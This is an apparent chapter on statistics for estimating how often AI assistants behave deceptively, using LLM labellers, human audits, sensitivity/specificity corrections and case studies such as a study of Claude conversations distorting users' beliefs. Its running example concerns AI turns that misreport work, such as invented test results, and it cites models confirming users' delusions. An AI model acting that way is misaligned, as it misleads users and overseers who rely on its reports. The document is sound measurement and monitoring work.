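### Collecting reference labels

The audit's readers should not know which turns the labeller flagged, because its verdict could sway them. Shuffling the 300 flagged turns among the 4,000 unflagged ones hides the verdicts. Readers also need the full written definition and the complete tool logs. They may lose concentration after hundreds of honest turns, so the developer can add a few turns known to be deceptive and check whether readers catch them.

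The audit should exclude the turns used to write the labeller's prompt, because a prompt adjusted to fit particular examples will look more accurate on those examples than on new ones. If the labeller will later be used on turns from new people, Anglin advises that no person's turns appear in both sets, so that a prompt fitted to someone's habits of speech is not tested on that same person.

The label counts need weights because each flagged turn that people read represents two flagged turns in the sample, while each unflagged one represents about 100. Without weights, dividing the 180 confirmed flags by all 181 positives found gives a sensitivity of 99.4%, but the weighted estimate is 78%. Weighting also raises the specificity estimate from 97.1% to 99.94%.

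Reading flagged turns is an efficient way to measure the false-positive rate. The 300 readings gave an estimate of 60 per 100,000, with a standard error of about 5. People would have to read about 250,000 random turns to get the same precision.

Sensitivity is much harder to measure because it depends on the missed cases. The audit found one missed turn, which is consistent with a rate of anywhere from 0.6 to 139 misses per 100,000 turns, so the labeller's sensitivity could be anywhere from 39% to 99%. Anglin calculates that estimating a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 percentage points takes about 245 positive items. If 115 in every 100,000 turns are positive, people would have to read about 213,000 random turns to find that many.

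The usual interval is also unreliable for percentages near 100%. In Anglin's simulations with fewer than 50 items, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time sometimes did so 60% of the time or less. The Wilson interval is safer because it shifts the estimate towards 50%, especially when there are few items. For a labeller that catches 88% of 30 positives, the usual interval runs from 76% to 99.6% and the Wilson interval from 72% to 95.5%.

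Labels on turns from the same user tend to be right or wrong together, which widens the interval further. If the 600 flags came from 40 users, the 300 that people read would average 7.5 per user. If correctness has a correlation of 0.3 between flags from the same user, the design effect is 2.95, so the 300 readings are equivalent to about 102 independent ones. Adjusting for having only 40 users reduces that to about 95. The Wilson interval for precision then runs from 50% to 69%, compared with 54% to 65% for 300 independent readings.

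Bootstrapping is an alternative, but resampling only whole users can produce intervals that contain the true value too rarely. With 20 people and about 30 texts each, Anglin found that intervals from resampling people contained the true value 91.7% of the time. Resampling people and then texts within each person raised this to 94.7%. Both methods added one artificial success and one artificial failure to stabilise the results. With only about three texts per person, the two-step method's intervals were slightly too wide.

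### When the readers are wrong or disagree

Human readers also make mistakes, and these distort the estimate most among the unflagged turns. Suppose the labeller missed nothing, but readers wrongly marked one honest turn in 4,000 as deceptive. The audit would probably still find about one apparent miss, and scaling it up would give the same 25 missed turns per 100,000 as in the running example. The estimate of missed turns could therefore come entirely from one reader's mistake.

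A second person should read every unflagged turn that the first reader marks as deceptive, and a third can settle disagreements. The second person should also check a random sample of the turns marked honest. If they reviewed only the turns marked deceptive, their corrections could only lower the estimate.

Some disagreements are over real borderline cases. Suppose two people read the 300 flagged turns independently. Both mark 165 as deceptive and 105 as honest, and they split on the other 30. A third reader calls half of the split cases deceptive, which gives the 180 confirmed turns. Counting only the 165 turns that both of the first two readers marked deceptive gives a rate of 82.5 correctly flagged turns per 100,000, while counting all 195 that either of them marked deceptive gives 97.5. The error budget can give this range next to the estimate of 90.

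Anglin notes that researchers may not want to treat human labels as the truth when capable language models disagree with them. They can report positive and negative agreement, which don't depend on who is right. Positive agreement is twice the number of items that both sides mark positive, divided by the total number of positive marks from both sides. It is 68% in the running example, and the equivalent figure for negatives is 99.96%. These figures describe the disagreement fairly, but researchers still have to decide whose labels count in order to publish a rate.

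Agreement can also mislead when people and the labeller make the same mistake. If both accept an invented test result because it looks plausible, the audit counts the labeller's miss as a correct negative.

### Anthropic's disempowerment study

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations with Claude that might distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. They sampled about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out irrelevant conversations, and the larger Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three scales measure the potential for distortion, and four cover risk factors such as the user's vulnerability. Of those three, "reality distortion potential", which includes Claude confirming a user's delusion, was most often rated severe,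 in 0.076% of conversations.

To check Opus's ratings, one person read 50 English conversations from user-feedback data and rated each on all seven scales, giving 350 labels. The researchers had included extra conversations that an early classifier rated severe. Opus matched the person's rating exactly for 74% of the labels and came within one level for 96%.

These results suggest that Opus and one careful reader understood the scales in broadly similar ways, but they are weak evidence for the 0.076%. Severe is within one level of moderate, so half of the severe ratings could have been moderate cases without lowering the 96%. The seven ratings of a conversation are also not independent, and each scale has only 50 labels. Even if Opus had made no false severe ratings in 50 conversations, its false-positive rate could still have been as high as 6%, or 6,000 per 100,000.

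The screening step makes the rate more believable because it let only 7.35% of the conversations through to Opus. But if Opus wrongly rated 1% of those as severe, the mistakes alone would add up to 73.5 per 100,000 conversations screened, nearly the whole published figure. A test with 50 conversations can't distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 0.01%.

Sharma and colleagues tested the screener separately on 5,000 feedback conversations. It discarded about 12% of those in which Opus found a moderate or severe problem of any kind, so the two-step process misses cases Opus alone would have caught. The screener kept 21.6% of the feedback conversations, about three times the share it kept in ordinary traffic, so error rates measured in one source may not hold in the other.

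The study also reports cases in which users appeared to act on distorted beliefs, at 0.048%, with an interval of 0.045% to 0.052% that covers only sampling error. The researchers had refined the prompt on a handful of confirmed cases, and argued that a classifier prone to false positives would have produced many obvious ones when they scanned the larger dataset. This is reasonable evidence against a false-positive rate of 1%, but a rate of 0.024% would produce half of the reported cases and could easily escape notice. Sharma and colleagues call their figures a likely lower bound because users may never return to report what happened, but this is true only if missed cases outnumber false positives.

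The study makes a good case that these conversations happen. Its estimate of how often they happen would improve most if people read a few hundred conversations from ordinary traffic that were flagged as severe, but Anthropic's privacy rules make this difficult.

### The four-country ChatGPT study

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, could read the conversations they studied, which were 202,590 conversations from 1,252 paid volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. One classifier sorted the conversations into work, coursework and personal use. Another sorted them by whether the user was asking for information, requesting a task, or expressing feelings and reflections. To check the classifiers, one author labelled about 50 random conversations per country without seeing the classifiers' labels, reading translations of those in Urdu and Portuguese. Dropping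 ambiguous cases left 194 conversations.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---:|---:|
| Work, coursework or personal | 88% | 0.82 |
| Asking, doing or expressing | 81% | 0.55 |

The second classifier had a serious problem with the "expressing" category that its overall figures don't show: sensitivity was 78%, but precision was only 35%. By the identity above, the classifier's share of expressive conversations would be about 2.2 times the human reader's. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella report that expressive use grew to roughly a fifth of conversations, but correcting for those error rates would lower that estimate to about 9%. They call the classifier's share a noisy upper bound, though their abstract reports the one-fifth figure without that caveat.

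The correction is rough. A sensitivity of 78% and a precision of 35% are consistent with 14 correct labels out of 40, which would give an interval for precision of 22% to 50%. Only one person read the conversations, so we don't know how often a second reader would have disagreed. This matters because many of the disputed conversations combined a personal disclosure with a practical request. Dropping ambiguous cases probably had little effect, since it removed only six.

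This validation works much better for a common category than a rare one. Because the author chose conversations at random within each country, the error rates can inform estimates for all 202,590 conversations, though not for ChatGPT users in general. But a random sample of 194 turns from the running example would contain only 0.2 deceptive turns on average. Sharma and colleagues avoided that shortage by oversampling severe cases, but their pooled agreement figures aren't weighted to reflect ordinary traffic.

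### Changing the labeller or the prompt

Labelling the same items with several models shows how much a result depends on the choice of labeller. Messing's Total Evaluation Error framework divides the variance of an average rating among its sources, including the items, the labelling models, the wording of the prompt and repeated runs. He applied it to 141 responses to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark, using three models to judge whether each response was safe.

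| Source of variance | Share | What it means |
|---|---:|---|
| Judge | 43.8% | Some judges are stricter overall |
| Item | 20.8% | Responses within a hazard category differ in safety |
| Item and judge in combination | 16.7% | Judges disagree about particular responses |
| Prompt and judge in combination | 12.4% | A new wording affects some judges more than others |
| Prompt wording alone | Under 0.5% | A new wording shifts all judges in the same direction |

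Wording matters more than the last row alone might suggest, because a developer with a single judge is also exposed to the 12.4% in the row above. Messing's rewordings also had to keep the same rubric, so his result is compatible with the large change that Fogliato and colleagues found when they altered the standard of evidence. In a separate test with multiple-choice questions, Messing excluded a wording that didn't ask for a letter and so produced many truncated answers. Scoring those answers as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%.

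These percentages probably won't carry over to other tasks. Three judges are very few for estimating how much judges vary, and most of the variance came from the 6% of responses that were not clearly safe. For a developer, the practical lesson is to try a different labelling model before another paraphrase of the prompt. Messing projected that using three judges and three prompts would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Adding more prompts and eight repeat runs would cut it by only another 5%, at 120 times the original cost.

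A larger sample does not reduce this kind of error. In Messing's simulation with comparisons of chatbot answers, 95% intervals based on one judge and one prompt contained the average across all judges and prompts only 78% of the time once there were 2,000 comparisons per model. Averaging over judges helps but can't remove mistakes that all the judges share. The mistakes may also depend on which model wrote the answer, which complicates comparisons between models.

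### Why repeated votes add little

Another common precaution is to run the same labeller several times and take the majority answer. This works if errors are independent across runs, but a labeller that mislabels a transcript once will usually mislabel it again. If the labeller has a 70% chance of wrongly flagging a particular honest turn on each run, a majority vote over 11 runs will wrongly flag it 92% of the time.

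In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2026) collected 52,500 judgements from seven open-weight models. Each model judged whether answers to 250 reasoning questions were correct, ten times each under three prompts. On the 150 questions from a balanced set, the correlation between two judgements of the same answer ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. Ten repeats were therefore equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent judgements, calculated by dividing the number of repeats by the design effect, with each answer as a cluster. Adding more repeats cannot raise this number above one divided by the correlation, which is 2 when the correlation is 0.5.

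Repeated judgements also let latent class models estimate a labeller's error rates without reference labels. The simplest version assumes that every item belongs to one of two hidden groups, positive or negative, and that the runs are independent within each group. If the labeller flags some items in nine runs out of ten and others in one out of ten, the model treats the first group as positive and estimates the labeller's error rate at about 10%. In theory, three runs per item are enough if the labeller flags positives more often than negatives.

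This reasoning fails when a labeller's runs are correlated. A labeller that makes the same mistake ten times out of ten looks perfectly reliable, so the model underestimates the labeller's errors. Zhang and Martinez compared the model's estimates with human labels in 42 combinations of labeller, prompt and question set. None of the model's 95% intervals for the false-positive rate contained the value based on human labels.

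Their own version, a beta-binomial model, adds a parameter for the correlation and needs at least five runs per item. Its intervals for the false-positive rate contained the human-based value in 90% of settings on the balanced questions but only 57% on a harder set. Most of the failures came from labellers that flagged negatives at least as often as positives, which the model can't represent without some reference labels. Even with the correlation parameter, the model underestimated the combined error rate of 25% by about 10 percentage points in simulations with a correlation of 0.75.

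The model estimated prevalence best when sensitivity and specificity added up to more than 1.8, with an average error of 2.7 percentage points. That error is tolerable in this experiment, where 24% to 49% of the answers were correct. For the developer, an error of that size would be 2,700 per 100,000, more than 20 times the estimated true rate.

Adding reference labels for 10% of the items greatly improved the prevalence estimates when the labeller was weak. The labels did not improve the classification of individual items. Zhang and Martinez caution that they chose the labelled items to match the real share of positives, so a random sample would help less. They also point out that methods based on the sampling design require fewer assumptions when people have labelled a random sample and the analyst needs only an overall rate. The developer's audit meets both conditions.

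### When nobody can read the conversations

In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups study Claude conversations through Anthropic Insights, the tool formerly called Clio. The groups were METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and research labs at Stanford and Oxford. Each designed its own study of about 250,000 conversations. The researchers wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the researchers received only the resulting categories and their sizes.

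Anthropic (2026) reports that its staff usually revise such questions over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't do this, because every new set of results needed a privacy review. They tested their questions on WildChat instead, where they could compare Claude's answers with the conversations. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude traffic does, which helps explain why some questions that worked there gave misleading results on Claude conversations.

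The flagged-rate equation shows how a labeller can pass one test and fail the other. Suppose a labeller wrongly flags 10 of every 100,000 casual turns and 510 of every 100,000 coding turns. From a test on casual chats, we would expect 10 false flags per 100,000 turns. If a tenth of real traffic were coding and the rest casual, the actual rate would be 60 per 100,000, as in the running example.

Some questions produce false positives because of how they are worded. Anthropic warned the researchers that if they ask Claude to name a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however minor. Such a question has a specificity of zero, so its flagged rate is 100% whatever the true rate. Anthropic recommends offering an answer such as "nothing notable", or using a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations first. It also warns that Claude's descriptions of categories sometimes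 overstate safety problems, partly because the tool's prompt slightly favours descriptions that make harm clear.

Anthropic withdrew one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the question was poorly worded. Staff could judge the question only from its results, so they would probably have missed a badly worded question that produced plausible results.

Outside records can replace some of the missing human checks. METR found that Claude's estimates of how long tasks take correlated with known completion times from an earlier study of developers. The correlation is encouraging, but estimates that were all twice as long as the real times would correlate just as well. In a separate study of its coding agent, Claude Code, Anthropic compared its classifier's labels with automatic records of code changes. The records showed changes in more than 90% of the sessions labelled as creating or modifying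 code. This figure resembles precision. Measuring sensitivity would require starting from all the sessions in which code changed and checking how many the classifier had labelled that way.

The developer could use tool logs in the same way. For each flagged claim that a test was run, software could check whether the run appears in the log. It would export only the totals. It could run the same check on unflagged turns to look for missed cases, but it would first have to identify which turns claim a test was run.

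## Correcting a rate with sensitivity and specificity

Solving the flagged-rate equation for the true rate gives a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The top line subtracts the false-positive rate from the flagged rate, and the bottom line scales the result up to allow for missed cases. For the running example:

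(0.0015 − 0.0006) / (0.7826 − 0.0006) = 0.00115, or 115 per 100,000

This is the same answer the audit table gave, because the sensitivity and specificity came from that table. So the formula adds nothing when people have already read a random sample of the traffic. It is useful when nobody is allowed to read that traffic, or when the developer wants to reuse error rates measured last month or on another dataset.

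Machine-learning researchers call the same formula "adjusted count". *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) credits it to a 2008 paper by George Forman and applies it to labels from LLM judges to estimate how often 17 models give authoritarian answers. For open-ended answers to psychometric questions, the corrected rate for one model, EuroLLM 9B, was 52%, with an interval from 33% to 100%. An answer counted as authoritarian only if three judges agreed, which probably lowered sensitivity and so made the formula's denominator small. The formula fails if sensitivity equals the false-positive rate, because the labeller then flags positives and negatives equally often and the flagged rate contains no information about the true rate.

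### How uncertain the corrected rate is

All three inputs to the formula are estimates. The delta method approximates their combined effect by multiplying the error in each input by how fast the result changes with that input. Let θ be the corrected rate and J be sensitivity + specificity − 1, a quantity known as Youden's index. The corrected rate changes by 1/J for each unit of change in the flagged rate, by (1 − θ)/J for specificity and by −θ/J for sensitivity. If the inputs come from independent samples, squaring these factors and multiplying each by the variance of its input gives:

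variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × spec(1 − spec)/m₀ + θ² × sens(1 − sens)/m₁] / J²

Here p is the flagged rate among n turns, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of reference negatives and reference positives.

Suppose the developer has not audited its own traffic and has only a calibration set, a separate collection of turns with reference labels. The labeller flags one of the 2,000 honest turns in this set and 78 of the 100 deceptive turns. The corrected rate is then 128 per 100,000.

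| Source of uncertainty | Data | Standard error it contributes, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---:|
| Flagged rate | 600 of 400,000 turns flagged | 7.9 |
| Specificity | 1 of 2,000 honest turns flagged | 64.0 |
| Sensitivity | 78 of 100 deceptive turns flagged | 6.8 |
| All three | | 64.9 |

The specificity term contributes 97% of the variance. The formula multiplies this term by (1 − θ)², which is almost 1 for a rare behaviour, and the sensitivity term by θ², which is tiny.

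The usual 95% interval runs from 1 to 255 per 100,000, but its lower end is too high. By an exact calculation, one false flag in 2,000 reference negatives is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 0.28%. The flagged rate is 0.15%, so all 600 flags could be false and the true rate could be zero. Labelling more traffic wouldn't help, because this uncertainty comes from the calibration set. Reducing specificity's contribution to the uncertainty to 10 per 100,000 would take about 98,000 reference negatives.

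The same thing happens in medicine. In an East African study, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, corrects this rate using an earlier validation study, which put the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%. The specificity estimate came from only 32 negatives, one of which tested positive. The corrected prevalence is 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four-fifths of the variance of the corrected estimate comes from estimating specificity from so few negatives.

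A correction this noisy can make the estimate less accurate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) cites a 2003 result by Matthias Greiner that the corrected estimate can have a higher mean squared error than the raw one. In the running example, the raw flagged rate has a typical error of 35.5 per 100,000, and correcting it with 2,000 reference negatives and 100 positives would raise that error to about 71. The developer would need about 8,400 negatives before the correction improved the estimate. Even so, I would publish the calibration result next to the raw rate, so that readers can see that false flags might explain the whole figure.

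### Negative estimates and Bayesian versions

If the measured false-positive rate is higher than the flagged rate, the corrected rate is negative. With a false-positive rate of 0.2%, for example, the developer's estimate would be −64 per 100,000. Either chance produced the mismatch or the error rates are wrong for this traffic. Edwards and colleagues recommend excluding such incompatible values when an analyst tries a range of plausible error rates.

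Analysts usually replace a negative estimate with zero. This is reasonable for a single published figure, but it biases an average of several estimates upward. If the behaviour never occurred and each month's estimate had a standard error of 65 per 100,000, replacing the negative estimates with zero would give an average of about 26. The developer should therefore keep the original negative values for later calculations.

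A Bayesian model avoids impossible values by restricting the true rate to between 0 and 1. *Bayesian analysis of tests with unknown specificity and sensitivity* (Gelman and Carpenter, 2020) treats the true rate, sensitivity and specificity as three unknowns and fits them jointly to three counts: the positive results in the survey, the positive results among known positives, and the negative results among known negatives. The analyst must also choose a prior distribution for each unknown, which describes what values seemed plausible before seeing the data.

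With flat priors, the developer's calibration set gives a median of about 105 per 100,000 and a 95% interval of roughly 10 to 185. The lower end depends on the prior, so the interval is less informative than it looks. A true rate of zero fits the counts about 40% as well as the best-fitting rate, so a prior with more weight on very low rates would bring the lower end down to zero. The model handles the boundary at zero properly, but it can't make up for the missing reference negatives.

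### The Santa Clara antibody survey

A dispute over a coronavirus survey in April 2020 centred on this problem. In *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues (2020) tested 3,330 residents recruited through Facebook advertisements, and 50 (1.5%) tested positive. Weighting the sample to match the county by postcode, sex and ethnicity raised the rate to 2.8%, and correcting for test errors under three sets of assumptions gave estimates from 2.5% to 4.2%. The researchers concluded that the county had 50 to 85 times as many infections as confirmed cases, which implied that the virus killed only 0.12% to 0.2% of those it infected.

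The preprint estimated specificity from 401 blood samples taken before the pandemic, two of which tested positive. That is a false-positive rate of 0.5%, but the preprint's own 95% interval for specificity allows a rate of up to 1.7%. Since only 1.5% of the residents tested positive, false positives could have accounted for all 50 positive results. The preprint noted that a specificity below 97.9% would reduce the prevalence estimate to less than 1%, with an interval that included zero.

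Gelman and Carpenter reanalysed the same counts without the demographic weights and got an interval from 0% to 1.8%. They also say that Bendavid and colleagues applied the delta method incorrectly, and that the method is unreliable anyway for small samples and probabilities near 0 or 1.

Bendavid and colleagues then revised the paper, using 13 studies of the test's specificity and three of its sensitivity. They pooled these as if the test had performed identically in all of them. Gelman and Carpenter object that the specificity results varied too much between studies for that to be true, as the statistician Will Fithian had also shown. Their second model lets each study have its own error rates, drawn from a common distribution, and treats the Santa Clara survey as one more draw. The results depended heavily on how much variation they allowed:

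| Analysis | Error rates | 95% interval for prevalence |
|---|---|---:|
| Bendavid and colleagues, April 2020, weighted | Three scenarios | 1.8% to 5.7% across all three |
| Gelman and Carpenter, first model | Same in every study | 0% to 1.8% |
| Gelman and Carpenter, second model, weak priors | Free to vary widely | 0% to 16% |
| Gelman and Carpenter, second model, stronger priors | Free to vary a little | 0.1% to 2.1% |

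The 16% is far above the 1.5% of people who tested positive because three studies are too few to show how much sensitivity varies, and the weak priors therefore allow the test to have missed most infections. The stronger priors rule that out by assumption. The journal version, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), combined 18 assessments of the test and reported 1.2% without weights (interval 0.7% to 1.8%) and 2.8% with weights (interval 1.3% to 4.2%).

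Gelman and Carpenter accept that the data are consistent with the original claims, but argue that the data are also consistent with an infection rate near zero. This matters for labelled traffic, where the flagged rate can be a tenth of the 1.5% in Santa Clara. If the specificity of a mass-produced blood test differs between studies, a language model's specificity probably differs much more between coding sessions and casual chats.

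### Lee and colleagues' interval for LLM judges

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, ICML 2026) adapts the Rogan–Gladen formula to LLM judges. Its confidence interval uses the variance formula above with adjustments for small samples. The method adds one success and one failure to the counts behind each of sensitivity and specificity, adds about two successes and two failures to the test data, shifts the interval's centre slightly, and cuts off any part of the interval below 0 or above 1.

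They tested it in simulations with 1,000 judged items and 200 calibration items, repeating each setting 10,000 times. The corrected intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw rate almost never did. They also used GPT-4.1-mini to judge which of two chatbot answers people had preferred on the Chatbot Arena website. Across six models, the corrected intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide and contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of 100 random splits of the data.

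These tests are reassuring for common outcomes. The simulations used sensitivities and specificities of 70% or 90% and moved the true rate in steps of 5 percentage points, so they did not cover anything close to a rate of 115 per 100,000 with a specificity of 99.94%. At that scale, the small-sample adjustment has a large effect. Adding one false flag to the one observed among the developer's 2,000 honest turns doubles the estimated false-positive rate and moves the centre of the interval from 128 to 66 per 100,000. The final interval is 0 to 245 per 100,000, which allows for a true rate of zero.

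Lee and colleagues also derive how to divide a fixed number of calibration items between positives and negatives:

negatives / positives ≈ (1/flagged rate − 1) × √((1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity))

For the running example, the rule gives about 35 honest turns for each deceptive one. It assumes that both error rates are small. An exact calculation with 78% sensitivity gives about 52, but the standard error is almost the same with either ratio. The analyst doesn't know the error rates beforehand, so the procedure starts with a pilot of, for example, ten turns of each kind. Ten honest turns are far too few to measure a specificity of 99.9%. If the labeller flagged none of them and eight of the ten deceptive turns, the rule would recommend nearly 400 honest turns per deceptive one. This mistake would widen the interval only a little, because specificity matters most.

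A developer who can collect reference labels could also estimate the rate from human reading alone. Lee and colleagues compare this with the corrected estimate for a labeller with equal sensitivity and specificity, assuming unlimited labelled traffic. If sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the corrected estimate is more precise only for true rates between about 17% and 83%. If both are below about 85%, it is never more precise. For a true rate of 115 per 100,000, both would have to exceed about 99.9% for the corrected estimate to be more precise.

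The developer's labeller has much better specificity than sensitivity, so that comparison doesn't apply directly. Putting the labeller's error rates into the variance formula, with a random sample of turns for calibration, gives a variance about 13% higher than counting the deceptive turns in that sample, so the estimate would be more precise without the labeller. Prediction-powered inference, a different way of combining the two sets of labels, makes better use of a random sample.

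### When error rates carry over to new data

Lee and colleagues claim that their estimate remains unbiased under distribution shift, meaning a difference between the calibration data and the data being measured. This is true for one kind of shift, in which the share of positives may differ by any amount but the labeller has the same sensitivity and specificity in both datasets.

Sensitivity and specificity don't depend directly on how common the behaviour is, so the developer can deliberately collect extra positives for its calibration set. Almost 5% of the turns in the set are deceptive, over 40 times the share in traffic. Of the 79 flagged turns, 78 are deceptive, but applying that 99% precision to real traffic would give a badly wrong answer because precision falls when the behaviour is rarer.

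Lee and colleagues justify the condition by noting that analysts normally use the same judge and prompt for both datasets. But the judge's error rates also depend on the transcripts. Their simulation of distribution shift varied the true rate in the calibration data from 25% to 75% while keeping the judge's error rates fixed, so it confirms the algebra but doesn't test whether the condition holds. They acknowledge that features such as response length may affect judgements, and suggest measuring error rates separately for short and long responses.

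Fiedler tested what happens when the condition fails. In his simulations, one model was truly 5 percentage points more accurate than another, and the analyst measured the judge's error rates on only one of them. The corrected comparison became more biased as the judge's performance on the two models diverged. At the largest divergence, where the judge's Youden's index was 0.3 on one model and 0.6 on the other, the corrected comparison was more biased than one using the raw labels.

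Fiedler then used real model answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known correct answers. The judge saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the right one. Fiedler measured the judge's error rates on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to a third of the questions, then applied those rates to both Qwen and Gemma 3 12B. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge and 95% intervals in brackets.

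| Subject | True difference | Raw labels | Corrected with Qwen's error rates | Corrected with each model's own error rates |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Maths | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) |

In biology, the correction turned a small advantage for Gemma into a large and apparently certain disadvantage. The judge marked 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers as correct, but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Using each model's own error rates removed the false certainty but made the interval too wide to be useful, because the judge barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. The maths result is perhaps more worrying, because the corrected interval excluded the true difference even though the measured difference in Youden's index between the models was small enough to be due to chance.

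Fiedler gives a formula for the bias from borrowed error rates, which holds for large calibration sets:

bias = [θ × (own sensitivity − borrowed sensitivity) − (1 − θ) × (own specificity − borrowed specificity)] / borrowed J

For Gemma in biology, where θ is its true accuracy of 76.6%, this predicts an error of about −46 points. The actual error was −52 points.

Fiedler recommends reporting sensitivity, specificity and Youden's index with intervals, and making weaker claims when the index is low. This is good advice, but it isn't enough for rare behaviours. The developer's labeller has an index of 0.78, higher than any in Fiedler's experiments, yet a calibration set with 2,000 honest turns still couldn't rule out a true rate of zero. When θ is close to zero, nearly all the bias comes from specificity, and the formula reduces to approximately:

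bias ≈ (own false-positive rate − borrowed false-positive rate) / J

### Easy negatives in the calibration set

Calibration sets often contain easy negatives. A developer who needs thousands of honest turns may take them from public chats, most of which are casual and rarely trigger a false flag. With the earlier example's 10 false flags per 100,000 casual turns and 510 per 100,000 coding turns, such a set would give a false-positive rate of 0.01% instead of 0.06%. Correcting with the wrong figure gives:

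(0.0015 − 0.0001) / (0.7826 − 0.0001) = 0.00179, or 179 per 100,000

The true rate is 115, so the correction moves the estimate further from the truth, from 150 to 179. Collecting more casual chats would only narrow the interval around the wrong answer. Testing the labeller on hard negatives causes the opposite error. If it flagged 1% of these borderline cases, the corrected rate would be about −1,100 per 100,000.

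Correcting each kind of turn separately solves the problem if the developer has reference negatives of each kind. The table assumes that coding makes up a tenth of the traffic and that sensitivity is the same for every kind of turn. All rates are per 100,000 turns.

| Kind of turn | Share of traffic | Flagged rate | False-positive rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Coding | 10% | 984 | 510 | 610 |
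| Everything else | 90% | 57 | 10 | 60 |
| All turns | 100% | 150 | 60 | 115 |

The condition now only has to hold within each row. It could still fail if the calibration set's coding turns were short snippets and the traffic contained hour-long agent sessions.

Testing the labeller on several products would show how far its error rates can be trusted on others. Suppose its false-positive rates on three products were 20, 60 and 140 per 100,000. For a fourth product with a flagged rate of 150 per 100,000, these give corrected rates of 166, 115 and 13. That range is far wider than the interval we would get by pooling the three products. The error budget should include this variation between products, as Gelman and Carpenter's second model does.

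The deceptive turns used to test the labeller can also be too easy. A developer reading turns at random would find a deceptive one only about once in every 870, so it may write its own examples instead, and invented lies tend to be blatant. If the labeller caught 95% of these invented lies, using that figure as its sensitivity would give a corrected rate of 95 per 100,000 instead of 115.

The developer can check the false-positive rate with little effort by reading a few flagged turns from the real traffic. Based on the casual-chat calibration set, the developer would expect only 10 of every 150 flags to be false, so about 47 of 50 flagged turns should be correct. Human readers would confirm only about 30. This check would not reveal an overestimated sensitivity.

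## Correcting a rate with a random human audit

If people may read some of the developer's own traffic, the developer doesn't have to borrow error rates from another dataset. The audit in the running example samples flagged and unflagged turns separately from the traffic that the rate describes, so the contributions of the two groups simply add up:

true rate = flagged share × precision + unflagged share × miss rate

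The miss rate is the share of unflagged turns that readers mark as positive. The two contributions are 90 and 25 per 100,000, which add up to an estimated rate of 115 per 100,000. A worse labeller makes this estimate noisier, but it is right on average however bad the labeller is, because the readers determine both precision and the miss rate.

### One transcript supplies most of the uncertainty

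The flagged contribution of 90 has a standard error of about 5.6 per 100,000. Some of that reflects chance in the number of flags, and the rest comes from reading only 300 of them. The unflagged contribution of 25 has a standard error of 25, because it rests on a single transcript. Variances add, so the standard error of the total is:

√(5.6² + 25²) = 25.6 per 100,000

One positive among 4,000 readings therefore accounts for about 95% of the variance. Reading the other 300 flagged turns would reduce the standard error only to 25.4, and labelling ten times as much traffic would reduce it to 25.3.

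The usual 95% interval runs from 65 to 165, which is too low at both ends. A better interval uses the exact limits for the missed turns, 0.6 to 139. Squaring the distance from each contribution's estimate to its limit, adding the squares and taking the square root gives an interval of about 88 to 230.

Moving readings between the two groups would barely help. Under the standard rule, published by Jerzy Neyman in 1934, the number of readings from each group is proportional to the group's size times the standard deviation of its labels. Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, derive a version for checking model labels, which assigns more readings to groups where the model's errors vary more. Under Neyman's rule, the developer would split its 4,300 readings into about 190 flagged turns and 4,110 unflagged ones, which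 is close to the actual split. Reducing the standard error for missed turns to 10 would take about 25,000 readings of unflagged turns.

### Looking where missed positives are likely

The developer can improve the estimate by splitting the unflagged turns into two groups. A second screen first scores every turn for how suspicious it looks. This screen could be a different model with a deliberately broad prompt, or software that looks for claims with no matching tool call. The 4,000 unflagged turns with the highest scores form one group, and the remaining unflagged turns form the other. People read 1,000 turns from the first group and 3,000 from the second, which is the same amount of reading as before.

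| Group | Turns in sample | Turns read | Positives found | Contribution per 100,000 | Standard error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 600 | 300 | 180 | 90 | 5.6 |
| Unflagged, highest scores | 4,000 | 1,000 | 22 | 22 | 4.6 |
| Unflagged, all others | 395,400 | 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 by the usual formula |

The total is 112, with an apparent standard error of 7.3. But the zero in the last row is misleading, because by the rule of three, finding no positives in 3,000 readings is still consistent with a rate of up to about 100 per 100,000. By the same one-sided standard, the upper bound on missed turns was 119 per 100,000 in the original audit and is about 121 in the new one. The redesign measures a large group of missed turns well but hardly changes the upper bound.

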